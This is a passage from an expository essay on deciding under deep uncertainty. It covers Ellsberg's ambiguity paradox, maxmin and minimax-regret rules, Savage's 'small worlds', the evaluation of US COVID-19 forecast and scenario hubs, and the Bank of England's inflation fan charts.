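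Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Binmore notes that a gambler who feels lucky at roulette but bets consistently has probabilities that satisfy the theory as well as anyone's. Only comparing them with results, for example in a calibration table, would show that they are wrong.

### Ninety balls and four bets

The challenge came in 1961 from Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, he accepted that bets can reveal beliefs, even about a single event. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle had imagined two cricket captains who throw a die, with Australia batting first on a one and England on any other number. Shackle argued that before a single throw, people can say only "we do not know" about who will bat first. Ellsberg replied that most people would bet on England and would offer good odds.

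Ellsberg's own example was an urn of 90 balls, of which exactly 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in an undisclosed proportion. A person must choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV, on one ball drawn at random.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet I** | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **Bet II** | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| **Bet III** | $100 | $0 | $100 |
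| **Bet IV** | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. Suppose such a person chooses the bet they think is more likely to win $100, and let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities they give to red, black and yellow.

1. They prefer I to II, so *r* > *b*.
2. Bet III wins with probability *r* + *y* and bet IV with probability *b* + *y*. They prefer IV to III, so *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*.
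3. Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts step 1.

No probabilities fit both choices, whatever the number of red balls or the size of the prize. Nor do any fit the rarer opposite pattern, II over I and III over IV. Both patterns break the sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair, so the amount it pays should not affect the choice between them.

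People who choose I and IV are choosing the bets with known chances of winning, one-third for bet I and two-thirds for bet IV. The chance could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds for bet II, and from one-third to certainty for bet III. Ellsberg called what puts people off "ambiguity", which depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and whether it agrees. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts. He expected to find it in the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. All three would count as deeply uncertain under RAND's later definition if experts could not agree on the odds.

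A second version uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown ratio. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but whichever colour it is, they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn. Knight had imagined the same comparison forty years earlier and supposed that someone who did not know the ratio would have to act as though the chances were equal, but Ellsberg found that many people did not. Many still preferred the known urn when only 49 of its balls were their colour. After drawing a small, evenly split sample from the unknown urn, they were less reluctant to bet on it, though their reluctance did not disappear.

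Ellsberg collected these answers informally and gave no percentages. Among the economists he asked, Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the rules, Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. Savage himself wanted to go on breaking them when Ellsberg last tested him, even though he had changed his answers when the French economist Maurice Allais caught him in a different inconsistency.

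### How common the preference is

Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern, although not everyone shows it. In one set of results, 47% of people avoided the unknown odds, 19% sought them out, and about a third did neither.

How averse people are to ambiguity depends heavily on the experimental setting. In 2012 Binmore and two colleagues looked for the share of red balls at which each person would switch from one bet to the other, once for a pair like I and II and once for a pair like III and IV. Someone who obeys the sure-thing principle switches at the same share both times. The researchers found very little aversion to ambiguity, and Binmore cites similar findings by Charness, Karni and Levin in 2013 and by Stahl in 2014. The key seems to be removing any suspicion that the experimenter can rig the draw. Briony Pulford found in 2009 that merely asking people whether they trusted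 the experimenter made them more averse to the unknown odds.

A suspicious person may have a good reason for choosing I and IV. If the experimenter can fill the urn after hearing the bet, there will be few black balls when the person bets on black and few yellow ones when the person bets on red or yellow. The two choices then no longer conflict, because the urn is different for each bet. Military planners are often in this position, since an enemy can look at their defences before choosing where to attack, whereas the weather does not respond to a flood wall.

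Binmore adds that expected utility predicts choices reasonably well only after researchers have both earned their subjects' trust and excluded some of them, such as those who cannot simplify a lottery whose prize is another lottery, or whose answers change with the wording of the question. In any case, a planner cannot decide whether to avoid unknown odds by counting how many people do.

### Choosing without a single probability

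In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule, which accounts for the usual answers. Instead of a single probability, the person has a set of probabilities that all seem reasonable. They work out each option's expected value under every probability in the set and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the 90-ball urn, the chance of black can be anything from zero to two-thirds, so the lowest expected values are about $33 for bet I, $0 for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV. The rule therefore selects I over II and IV over III.

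It applies in the same way to the electricity company's choice between building a large station now and building a small one that it can extend. If we leave the unlisted shock aside, suppose the director can say only that the probability *p* of high demand is between 0.3 and 0.8.

| | Expected value if *p* = 0.3 | Expected value if *p* = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build large now** | 16 | 76 | 40 |
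| **Build small, extend later** | 38 | 68 | 20 |

Maxmin compares 16 with 38 and starts small.

The last column is for another rule, minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would yield. If demand is high, the large station is best and the small one has a regret of 20. If demand is low, the small station yields 20 and the large one loses 20, so the large one has a regret of 40. A planner using this rule chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which again means starting small. Maxmin is based only on how badly a plan might do, whereas minimax regret also counts the profits a cautious plan would miss.

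Regret cannot explain the choices people make about the urn, however. The largest regret is $100 for bet I, if the ball is black, and also $100 for bet II, if it is red. The same is true of III and IV. As Ellsberg observed, someone who followed the rule would be indifferent between the bets in each pair.

His own proposal lies between maxmin and ordinary expected value. The person makes a best guess at the probabilities, decides how far to trust it on a scale *c* from 0 to 1, and scores each option as

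*c* × (expected value on the best guess) + (1 − *c*) × (lowest reasonable expected value).

Suppose the director's best guess is that high demand has a 75% chance. On that guess, the large station is worth 70 and the small one 65. The scores are 16 + 54*c* for the large station and 38 + 27*c* for the small one. They are equal when *c* is about 0.81. Below that level of confidence, the director should start small, even though their best guess favours the large station.

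A follower of Savage would object that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best guess already gives them their proper weight. Ellsberg imagines a cautious person replying that they would act on their best guess if the bet were for pennies, but when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they might reasonably expect to lose. That reply has some force if they have a reason to distrust the guess. If they merely dislike losing, Savage's theory already accounts for it, because utility can weigh large losses more heavily than equal gains.

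The director doesn't need any of these rules if they are willing to use the middle of the range. At *p* = 0.55, the expected values are 46 for large and 53 for small, so the ordinary calculation gives the same answer.

### Where the rules run into trouble

When the rules disagree, the answer often depends on where someone has set the bounds of the range. Under maxmin, a planner builds large only if the lower bound is above two-thirds, the original break-even point. Raising the upper bound from 0.8 to 0.99 would change nothing, but one pessimistic adviser can decide the outcome alone by pulling the lower bound below two-thirds.

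Regret can take account of both edges if the director measures it in expected values. Call the edges *a* and *b*, with the break-even point between them. At *a* the large station falls short of the small one by 40 − 60*a*, and at *b* the small one falls short of the large one by 60*b* − 40. The large station has the smaller worst shortfall when

40 − 60*a* < 60*b* − 40, so (*a* + *b*)/2 > 2/3.

The rule therefore gives the same answer as a single probability at the middle of the range. If the range is 0.5 to 0.9, the midpoint is 0.7, so the rule selects building large, while maxmin still selects starting small.

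The urn's instructions fix the limits of the range of probabilities, but a planner has to choose them. Savage admitted that his theory implied he could find his own probability of a Democratic president to any number of decimal places, which he could not do. He later called a set of probabilities a "tempting" way to represent such unsure opinions. But a director who cannot say whether the best estimate is 0.55 or 0.6 may be no better able to say whether the lower limit is 0.3 or 0.35. Ellsberg thought the worst reasonable case might be easier to settle than a best guess, which could "vary almost hourly with his mood". He may be right where hard limits exist, as they do in the urn, but demand for electricity in thirty years has no such limit. The director could instead weight each value in the range by its plausibility. Savage rejected this as a way of representing doubt, because the weighted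 average is again a single probability.

Maxmin can also lead people to make plans that they later abandon. Suppose that somebody draws a ball from the 90-ball urn and will announce whether it is yellow. Bets III and IV both win if it is yellow. Otherwise, III is a bet on red and IV is a bet on black. Before the announcement, a maxmin chooser prefers IV. If the ball is not yellow, it must be one of the 30 red balls or the 0 to 60 black ones. After updating every probability in the set, the chooser finds that red has a chance of at least one-third and black may have none, so they now prefer bet III.

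A trader could exploit this change of mind. Someone who starts with bet III would pay $10 to exchange it for IV, and if they then learned that the ball is not yellow, they would pay another $10 to exchange it back. Whatever colour comes up, they end with at least $10 less than if they had kept bet III.

People who foresee the problem can avoid the trader, but they may then refuse free information. Suppose they can choose between bets III and IV either before or after the announcement. If they choose before, they take bet IV, which has an expected value of $67. If they wait, they know they will bet on red if the ball is not yellow, which leaves them with bet III, whose lowest expected value is $33. By their own rule, they should be willing to pay up to about $33 not to hear the announcement first. Someone who follows Savage would never pay to avoid information, because they could always listen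 and then act as they would have without it.

Defenders of the rule can answer that people should settle on a complete plan and keep to it. A company can do this by signing a contract, although it then loses the chance to adapt to surprises. The problem arises when different plans have different worst cases, as they would if the company were choosing between a gas power station that does worse when demand is low and spare batteries that pay off only when supply is short. In the original power station example, low demand is the worse case for both designs. Under maxmin, *p* is therefore 0.3 throughout, and the director can update that figure from a market survey of known reliability like any other probability.

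Minimax regret has a different weakness, because adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the other two. Suppose an engineer adds a giant station that would yield 150 if demand is high and lose 150 if it is low. Its largest regret is 170, so the engineer rejects it. But adding it raises the small station's regret to 70 when demand is high, while the large station's largest regret is only 50, so the engineer now chooses the large station. A consultant who wanted that result could get it by proposing an extravagant third option.

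Cautious rules also tend to favour whatever an organisation already does. Ellsberg noted that people usually know the odds of familiar activities better than those of new ones, so a rule that penalises unknown odds will favour familiar activities even when they are risky. He added that confidence in the familiar may rest on ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". An electricity company with decades of data on gas-fired power stations could prefer building another one to battery storage for this reason, but a trend break would make those data misleading.

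### Small worlds

Savage did not think anyone could apply his theory to the whole of life. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to list every possible state of the world, consider every policy for the rest of their life in full detail, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and said people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. In practice, they leave most decisions until they arise and confine their attention to a "small world" in which looking ahead is feasible. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgment and experience. His son, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), likewise reads the theory as a guide to the best choice only within small worlds.

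Binmore reads these remarks as a ban on applying the theory outside a small world, and compares economists who apply it everywhere to people who use flat geometry for the whole round earth. The original passage is narrower, since it used "utterly ridiculous" for fixing a policy for an entire life. But the picnic example supports him, and so does his account of what a person must do to apply the theory. They have to imagine every piece of news that might arrive, ask what they would then believe, and adjust the answers until they are consistent. They have probabilities that no news can upset only after doing all this. Someone who hasn't done it may reasonably change their mind about which of two familiar outcomes is more likely when an unforeseen event occurs.

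Even a small world can give misleading probabilities, because its "consequences" are uncertain too. Savage discusses a man named Jones who is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for. Suppose that dry and wet summers are equally likely, and that a convertible is worth three times as much to him in a dry one. If he can have a free convertible either only if the summer is dry or only if it is wet, he will choose dry. Even if he follows every rule of the theory, an observer who assumed that the prize was worth the same in all weathers would conclude that he gave a dry summer a probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2. Savage thought people unlikely to make this mistake, but he could not find a practical test for it, and took that as a reason for caution. The danger seems greater over forty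 years, because money may be worth more to the company in some futures than in others.

The 90-ball urn is a very small world, because everyone knows the three possible colours and what each bet pays. Binmore suggests that the usual experiments present the urn as though it were part of a larger world, in which the experimenter may be trying to trick the subjects. Unless that explains their choices, the urn shows that people can know every possible outcome and still decline to assign probabilities, so working in a small world does not remove every difficulty.

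### When the list has a gap

The urn example does not help with the opposite problem, in which the list of possibilities is incomplete. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) explains that rules such as maxmin do not require exact probabilities, but still require a complete table of plans, possible states of the world and results. If nobody has thought of an invention, none of the probabilities in the director's set account for it.

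Savage dealt with gaps by adding states to the table. In another of his examples, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. If he is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, he can divide each of the two states, good and rotten, in two, which gives four. This works for any doubt he can put into words, but not for possibilities that haven't occurred to him.

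The director can instead reserve some probability for "something else". If they reserve 10%, a 55% chance of high demand and a 45% chance of low demand shrink proportionally, to 49.5% and 40.5%. To give the reserved probability a clear meaning, the director could list every cause of serious trouble they can think of, seal the list, and bet on whether the next serious trouble will be on it. Somebody could even compare the lists in old plans with what later happened, and count how often serious trouble was not on the list. The followers of Ramsey and de Finetti have a good case here, since people can bet on an event that they cannot describe.

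To calculate an expected value, the director also needs to know what each plan would yield if "something else" happened. An unlisted event might make the station worthless or greatly increase demand. Suppose the director uses *p* = 0.55, which puts the small station ahead by 7 across the listed outcomes. Reserving 10% for unlisted events reduces that lead to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. To reverse the choice, the large station would have to outperform the small one by more than 63, on average, across the unlisted events. The director can debate whether so large a gap is plausible, but the 10% probability alone can't show which station would do better in those events, or by how much.

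Planners can get round part of this by dividing up the future by results instead of causes. Helgeson describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston, in which analysts asked whether the existing system would meet a year's demand for water with at least 95% reliability. They split future climates into two groups, which he labels "too dry" and "wet enough". Every combination of rainfall and temperature falls into one group or the other, so no climate is left out. But "too dry" covers both slight and disastrous shortages, so the planners cannot put a single value on it. The division also covers only the causes in their model, and something outside it, such as a poisoned reservoir, could leave the city short of water even in a very wet year.

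When something happens that the director had not listed, Binmore proposes keeping the old outcomes' probabilities and giving the new outcome a range. Suppose some households have begun to leave the grid, and the director wants to know the probability that most households will. If that could happen only as a form of low demand, which already had a 45% chance, the probability is between 0 and 45%. Binmore would then judge a plan by some average of the two limits. But if the new outcome could occur with either high or low demand, the old probabilities don't limit it, and the range is 0 to 100%.

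## COVID-19 in the United States: forecasts for weeks, scenarios for months

The director of the electricity company would wait decades to learn whether 10% was a sensible probability to reserve for "something else", but epidemic forecasters can check their probabilities within months. When COVID-19 spread through the United States in 2020, dozens of teams began predicting its course, and their predictions could be compared with a new count of deaths every week.

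Two projects coordinated this work, each covering a different time horizon. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. It collected forecasts of what would happen over the next few weeks, whatever the cause. Researchers started the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020, when the first vaccines were about to become available. It collected projections of what would happen over the next three to twelve months if certain assumptions held.

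The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 18* (2024) explains why forecasts cover weeks and scenarios cover months. The course of a new infection is hard to predict more than three or four weeks ahead, even with the best models, because of chance events and changes in policy, behaviour and treatment. But many policy decisions require figures for months ahead.

### Pooling forecasts a few weeks ahead

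Each team in the Forecast Hub gave its forecast of deaths as 23 quantiles. If a team's 2.5% quantile is 200 deaths, it sees a 2.5% chance that the count will be 200 or lower. If its 97.5% quantile is 500, it sees a 95% chance that the count will fall between 200 and 500. The hub combined the teams' forecasts into an "ensemble", at first by averaging their figures at each quantile. From late July 2020 it used the median instead, which a single extreme forecast barely affects.

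Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. For each forecast interval, their score adds the interval's width to a penalty if the number of deaths falls outside it. The penalty is four times the distance of the miss for a 50% interval and forty times for a 95% interval. If a team's 50% interval is 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the score for that interval is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. The full score combines eleven such intervals with the error of the median. As with Brier's score, lower is better, and forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

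The ensemble had 39% less error than a naive forecast that repeated the latest week's deaths with a spread based on past changes. Its 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals 53% of the time. Most individual teams were much more overconfident.

Forecast error grew with the horizon. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Two teams forecast twenty weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that horizon was 2.9 to 4 times its one-week level. Most of the growth at long horizons came from forecasts that were too low, because the models did not allow enough for another wave.

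Most models' intervals contained the result about as often four weeks ahead as one week ahead, because teams widened their intervals to reflect their greater uncertainty about later weeks. Forecasts were less accurate at four weeks, but in one sense more useful, because the naive forecast deteriorated faster than many of the others. Eleven models beat it at one week and nineteen at four.

### When the epidemic changed direction

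Forecasters of deaths could use reported cases as an early signal, since those counts already included many of the people who would die in the next few weeks, but forecasters of cases had no such signal. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) examined 9.7 million case forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. Only seven of the 22 teams they compared beat the naive forecast for states and territories.

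The forecasts did worst when cases were rising or falling fast. Teams generally predicted too few cases as they rose and too many as they fell, and they most often forecast a rise when the epidemic was about to peak. As cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the later Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the actual case counts fell inside the 95% intervals. In November 2020 this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts for the following week. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, case counts for most states fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

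Lopez and colleagues identified the phases of the epidemic with hindsight, so their results for each phase should be read with some caution. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals miss one time in twenty, and those misses tend to fall in the surprising weeks. Cramer and colleagues point out that judging forecasts only at turning points would also reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic changes. But hindsight cannot explain all of the failure, since most teams' intervals were also too narrow over the whole period. Forecasts were often usable four weeks ahead between waves, but not even one week ahead when a wave was starting.

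### Four scenarios at a time

In nearly every round of the Scenario Modeling Hub, the organisers chose two factors, gave each two settings, and asked every team to project all four combinations. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, May 2021) presented Round 4, which combined higher or lower vaccination with stronger or weaker precautions, such as masks and distancing. Its projections covered April to September 2021. In other rounds, one factor was how easily a new variant spread, or whether children could be vaccinated.

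For each scenario the teams again submitted 23 quantiles, but after the first few rounds the hub changed how it combined them. Suppose one model gives a 95% interval of 8,000 to 12,000 hospital admissions a week and another gives 28,000 to 32,000. Averaging the quantiles produces an interval of 18,000 to 22,000, a range to which both models give almost no probability. The hub instead averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each level of admissions. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, this method produces a 95% interval of about 8,300 to 31,700, with most of the probability near the two ends.

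The first method treats the models as imperfect measurements of the same thing, so their errors should cancel. The second treats them as competing accounts of how the epidemic works, one of which may be right. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, explain that the second suits longer horizons, where no single model is likely to capture all the uncertainty. However, one outlying model can make the interval very wide, so the hub often dropped the highest and lowest probability at each level before averaging.

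This procedure amounts to assigning probabilities to the models. RAND's definition of deep uncertainty includes disagreement about the right model, and the hub dealt with that disagreement by weighting each team equally. It did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

### Wrong assumptions or wrong models

A projection can be wrong because the scenario was unrealistic or because the model was poor. For example, a model that assumes 70% of people are vaccinated may predict too many deaths only because 80% were. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two kinds of error in the fourteen rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022.

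They first checked the assumptions by comparing each factor's real value with its two settings. They found suitable data for 19 of the 28 factors, and the real value fell between the settings for 14 of those. In Round 4, actual vaccination lay between the two settings in only 3 of 26 weeks. They found no sufficiently detailed data on precautions such as masks.

The evaluation excluded every week after an unexpected variant began causing more than half of infections. For the remaining weeks, it scored only the scenario closest to what had happened, or two scenarios if it was unclear which was closer. For these scenarios, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 79% of the observed values for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. A typical individual model's intervals contained about 40%.

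Howerton and colleagues call the ensemble's coverage "near target levels", which is generous. Its 95% intervals missed about one result in five instead of one in twenty, even after the researchers used hindsight to choose the best scenario and exclude the weeks disrupted by a new variant. A health official reading the projections at the time could not have made those adjustments. The ensemble also anticipated only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing. However, its error for hospital admissions was 39% lower than that of a naive forecast of no change, so the projections were somewhat informative several months ahead.

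Errors in the scenario assumptions could not be cleanly separated from errors in the models. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the best projections. They did so in 24 of 42 comparisons. In some of the others, a wrong assumption and a wrong model offset each other, which made the ensemble's projection accurate.

### The variant that was not on the list

The discarded weeks matter most for planning. Three variants became dominant within nine months, and each made some rounds of projections obsolete because their scenarios had not included it.

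| Variant | Date it passed half of US infections | Rounds it overtook | Usable weeks, where listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpha** | 3 April 2021 | 1 | 13 |
| **Delta** | 26 June 2021 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 22, 16 and 13 (Rounds 2 to 4) |
| **Omicron** | 25 December 2021 | 9 | 13 |

Howerton and colleagues put the total at seven of the fourteen published rounds, although the rounds they name add up to six. They report that scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average. That average seems to include rounds that no variant overtook, because 22 weeks is the longest figure listed for any round that was overtaken. About three months was more typical. Officials had even less time to use the results, since the hub took an average of five weeks to release projections after fixing the scenarios. Delta became dominant only six weeks after Round 4 was published.

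The four scenarios differ only in the two chosen factors and share every other assumption, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. In Round 4, all four assumed that no variant like Delta would take over. That assumption failed in the high-vaccination and low-vaccination scenarios alike, and neither better data on masks nor a fifth team would have helped. The hub cancelled Round 10 before publication because Omicron had arrived.

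Even when the scenarios included a variant, the accuracy of the projections varied. Rounds 6 and 7 included Delta and covered the range of how easily it spread, but the ensemble did worse than in any other period. The errors came from the models rather than the choice of scenarios. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people had relaxed their precautions in early summer, when cases were low.

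Rounds 11 and 12, on Omicron, went much better. Their three-month projections of cases and hospital admissions beat the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, even though the Hub updated those every week. The comparison somewhat favours the scenarios, because Howerton and colleagues selected the closest ones afterwards. But the teams had learned a good deal about the variant from early South African data, and behaviour in the United States stayed fairly stable. When the right branch was known, three months could be easier to predict than a single week at the start of an unexpected wave.

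From Round 13, the hub reserved one factor for a variant that did not yet exist. By Round 16, it had replaced individual strains with broad categories based on how well variants escaped existing immunity. Like "some large bill" in the household example, a broader category is more likely to cover what happens. Howerton and colleagues count these later scenarios as valid throughout, but they had no data on immune escape that could have shown otherwise.

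### Odds within a branch, none between branches

The hub gave probabilities for what would happen in each scenario but none for the scenarios themselves. Suppose a hospital manager must decide in spring whether to pay for extra beds in the autumn. The projections give a 5% chance of running out of beds if no new variant appears and a 40% chance if one does. If *q* is the probability of the new variant, the overall chance of running out is

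0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q* = 0.05 + 0.35*q*.

The hub supplies the 5% and the 40%, but the manager has to supply *q*. Without it, the overall chance could be anything from 5% to 40%. If the beds cost $1 million and would prevent a $5 million loss when needed, they are worth buying when the overall chance is above 20%, which happens when *q* is above 43%. With the projections, the manager only has to judge whether *q* is above that threshold instead of forecasting the whole epidemic.

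Suppose there is also a 20% chance of something that neither scenario covers, and that *q* is 30% if it does not happen. The listed branches contribute 0.8 × 0.155, or about 12%. The unlisted event adds between 0 and 20 percentage points, depending on how likely it is to fill the hospital. The total is between 12% and 32%, so the manager can no longer tell whether it is above or below 20%, even if every projection is perfectly calibrated.

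The hub had good reasons not to supply *q*. Often one of the two factors was a decision, such as whom to vaccinate, that the officials reading the projections would make themselves. For variants, there were few past cases to base a probability on, and those were soon out of date. At the end of 2021 a forecaster could have pointed to three takeovers in nine months and given high odds of another within the year. Anyone still using that rate in 2026 would have been badly wrong. CDC's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) reports that no variant with a significant ability to escape immunity had become dominant since JN.1 in 2024.

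### What the scenarios were used for

Officials sometimes didn't need *q*, because they wanted to know how much difference a policy would make. On 2 November 2021, members of the hub presented Round 9 to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises CDC on vaccines. The teams projected that vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 would prevent 7–9% of cases, hospital admissions and deaths across all ages by mid-March, even without a new variant. The committee recommended the vaccine for that age group.

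In September 2022 the committee considered who should receive boosters that targeted both the original virus and Omicron. According to Loo and colleagues, the hub projected that offering these boosters to all adults instead of only those aged 50 and over would cut hospital admissions by more than 20% and deaths by more than 15%. The committee recommended offering them widely. Loo and colleagues also say Round 14 supported the White House's successful push to have boosters ready in September instead of November.

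Loo and colleagues belong to the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, so they are not independent judges of its influence. However, the hub lists committee slides and a published recommendation that used its results. These show that the committee saw the projections, but not that they changed its decision.

The booster decision resembles that of Savage's businessman, who would buy the property whichever party won. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022) reported that a wider booster campaign would reduce hospital admissions by more than 15% with or without a new variant. If that benefit outweighs the cost in both branches, planners can choose the campaign without knowing whether a new variant will appear. The estimates were rough. Without a new variant, the campaign would prevent 348,000 admissions, with a 95% interval from 64,000 extra admissions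 to 759,000 fewer. The argument also covers only the listed branches. The hub warned that a real new variant might be very different from its hypothetical one, and a variant that completely escaped the boosters would have removed much of the benefit.

Researchers also can't check these comparisons the way they check a forecast, because only one of the two policies ever happens. Omicron took over midway through the period for which the hub had projected the 7–9% benefit, so even the course of the epidemic with vaccination no longer matched the scenario. A model that projects the next wave at half its true size may still rank two policies correctly, but the coverage of its 95% intervals doesn't measure this.

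### The hubs in 2025 and 2026

Both hubs still operate. CDC's *Behind the Model* says that the agency's forecasting centre now coordinates the Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. In June 2025 the hub began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. Teams still submit 23 quantiles, and the hub still takes the median.

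In mid-October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 3,600 hospital admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. Twelve groups contributed. CDC warns on the page that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes. The case forecasts had ended five years earlier because of this weakness.

The Scenario Modeling Hub has moved further towards comparing policies. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes its nineteenth round, in which eight teams made projections for April 2025 to April 2026. The scenarios varied two decisions: whether to recommend vaccination for everyone eligible or only for people at high risk, and whether to start in late June or mid-August. The teams also projected a year with no vaccination. Compared with that, vaccinating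 high-risk people from August would prevent 90,000 hospital admissions, and extending the recommendation to everyone eligible would prevent another 26,000. Starting earlier would prevent 15,000 more, but the interval around that estimate ran from 3,000 extra admissions to 33,000 fewer.

CDC's summer outlook for 2026 treats variants as a branch with two scenarios. In one, no new variant with significant immune escape appears, and in the other, a variant with moderate immune escape does. Each scenario has a 90% interval for hospital admissions. In the second, the model randomly draws the date when the variant's introduction peaks, from mid-June to mid-September. CDC therefore gives probabilities for when the variant would arrive but not for whether it will. It says only that a larger summer wave "remains possible". It also mentions a candidate, BA.3.2, which had some ability to escape immunity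 in laboratory studies and made up about 4% of samples in early spring. A hospital manager who wanted to estimate *q* would have to start from that evidence.

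## The Bank of England: probability bands around an inflation forecast

The COVID-19 modellers left their readers to judge how likely each scenario was, but for most of the past thirty years the Bank of England has judged the probabilities of different inflation rates itself and published them. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets an interest rate, Bank Rate, to keep inflation at a target, now 2%. A change in the rate can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices, so the committee has to act on forecasts. It publishes new forecasts every quarter for about the next three years.

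From 1993 the Bank drew its inflation forecast as a line inside a shaded area that extended above and below the line by the average forecast error of the previous ten years. Readers concentrated on the line and treated the edges of the shading as limits, although the Bank expected inflation to fall outside them nearly half the time. In February 1996 it switched to a fan chart, a set of coloured bands that widen and fade as the forecast reaches further ahead. Together the bands cover 90% of the probability, and the remaining 10% lies in the white space around them.

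### A most likely path, a width and a skew

In *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), the Bank's economists Britton, Fisher and Whitley explained how the committee and its staff built the chart, starting with the mode, the single most likely path for inflation. The width of the bands came from the forecast errors of the previous ten years, and the committee could widen or narrow the bands if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past.

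The committee set the skew by judgement. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and their members received windfalls. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought they were much more likely to spend above that amount than below it. To quantify such a risk, the staff ran a model with the alternative assumption and noted how far inflation moved. The committee then gave the alternative a probability. If a risk would add 1.2 percentage points to inflation and has a 20% probability, it contributes 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 points. The sum of these contributions is the gap between the mode and the mean, or expected value.

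The curve behind the bands is a "two-piece normal" distribution. It joins halves of two bell curves at the mode *m*, one with standard deviation (a measure of spread) σ₁ for values below *m* and the other with σ₂ for values above it:

f(*x*) = 2 / [(σ₁ + σ₂)√(2π)] × exp[−(*x* − *m*)² / (2σ²)], where σ is σ₁ below *m* and σ₂ above it.

The chance that inflation exceeds the mode is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean exceeds the mode by about 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁). If the two halves are equally wide, the distribution is the ordinary bell curve.

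The Independent's *Forecasts aren't a map of the future* reports that in August 1998 the Bank saw a 50% chance that inflation would be between about 1.9% and 3.3% in the third quarter of 2000. Suppose the mode was 2.5%, the target at the time. The Bank drew each band with equally likely values at its two edges, so a 50% band extends 0.674 standard deviations on each side of the mode.

- Below the mode, σ₁ = 0.6 / 0.674 = 0.89.
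- Above the mode, σ₂ = 0.8 / 0.674 = 1.19.
- A 90% band extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, from 1.0% to 4.5%.
- The chance of inflation above 2.5% is 1.19 / 2.08, or 57%.
- The mean is 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 2.74%.

The mean is 0.24 points above the mode, a skew that the single risk in the earlier example would produce. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to centring the chart on the mode, because the mode understates average inflation when the risks are mostly on the upside. In this example, a committee that looked only at the mode would think it was exactly on target.

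### How often inflation stayed inside the bands

*Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), the Bank's first review of the charts' record, could compare only 22 two-year forecasts with results. A correct 90% band would miss about two of the 22. Even if the forecasts had been independent, a correct band would have missed four or more about 17% of the time. They were far from independent, since two forecasts made three months apart cover most of the same two years. Neither a few misses nor a clean record could therefore show whether the bands were right.

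The financial crisis was a harder test. Inflation rose to 5.2% in September 2008 and had fallen to 1.1% a year later. Output fell by about 6%, far outside the growth bands the Bank had drawn in 2007.

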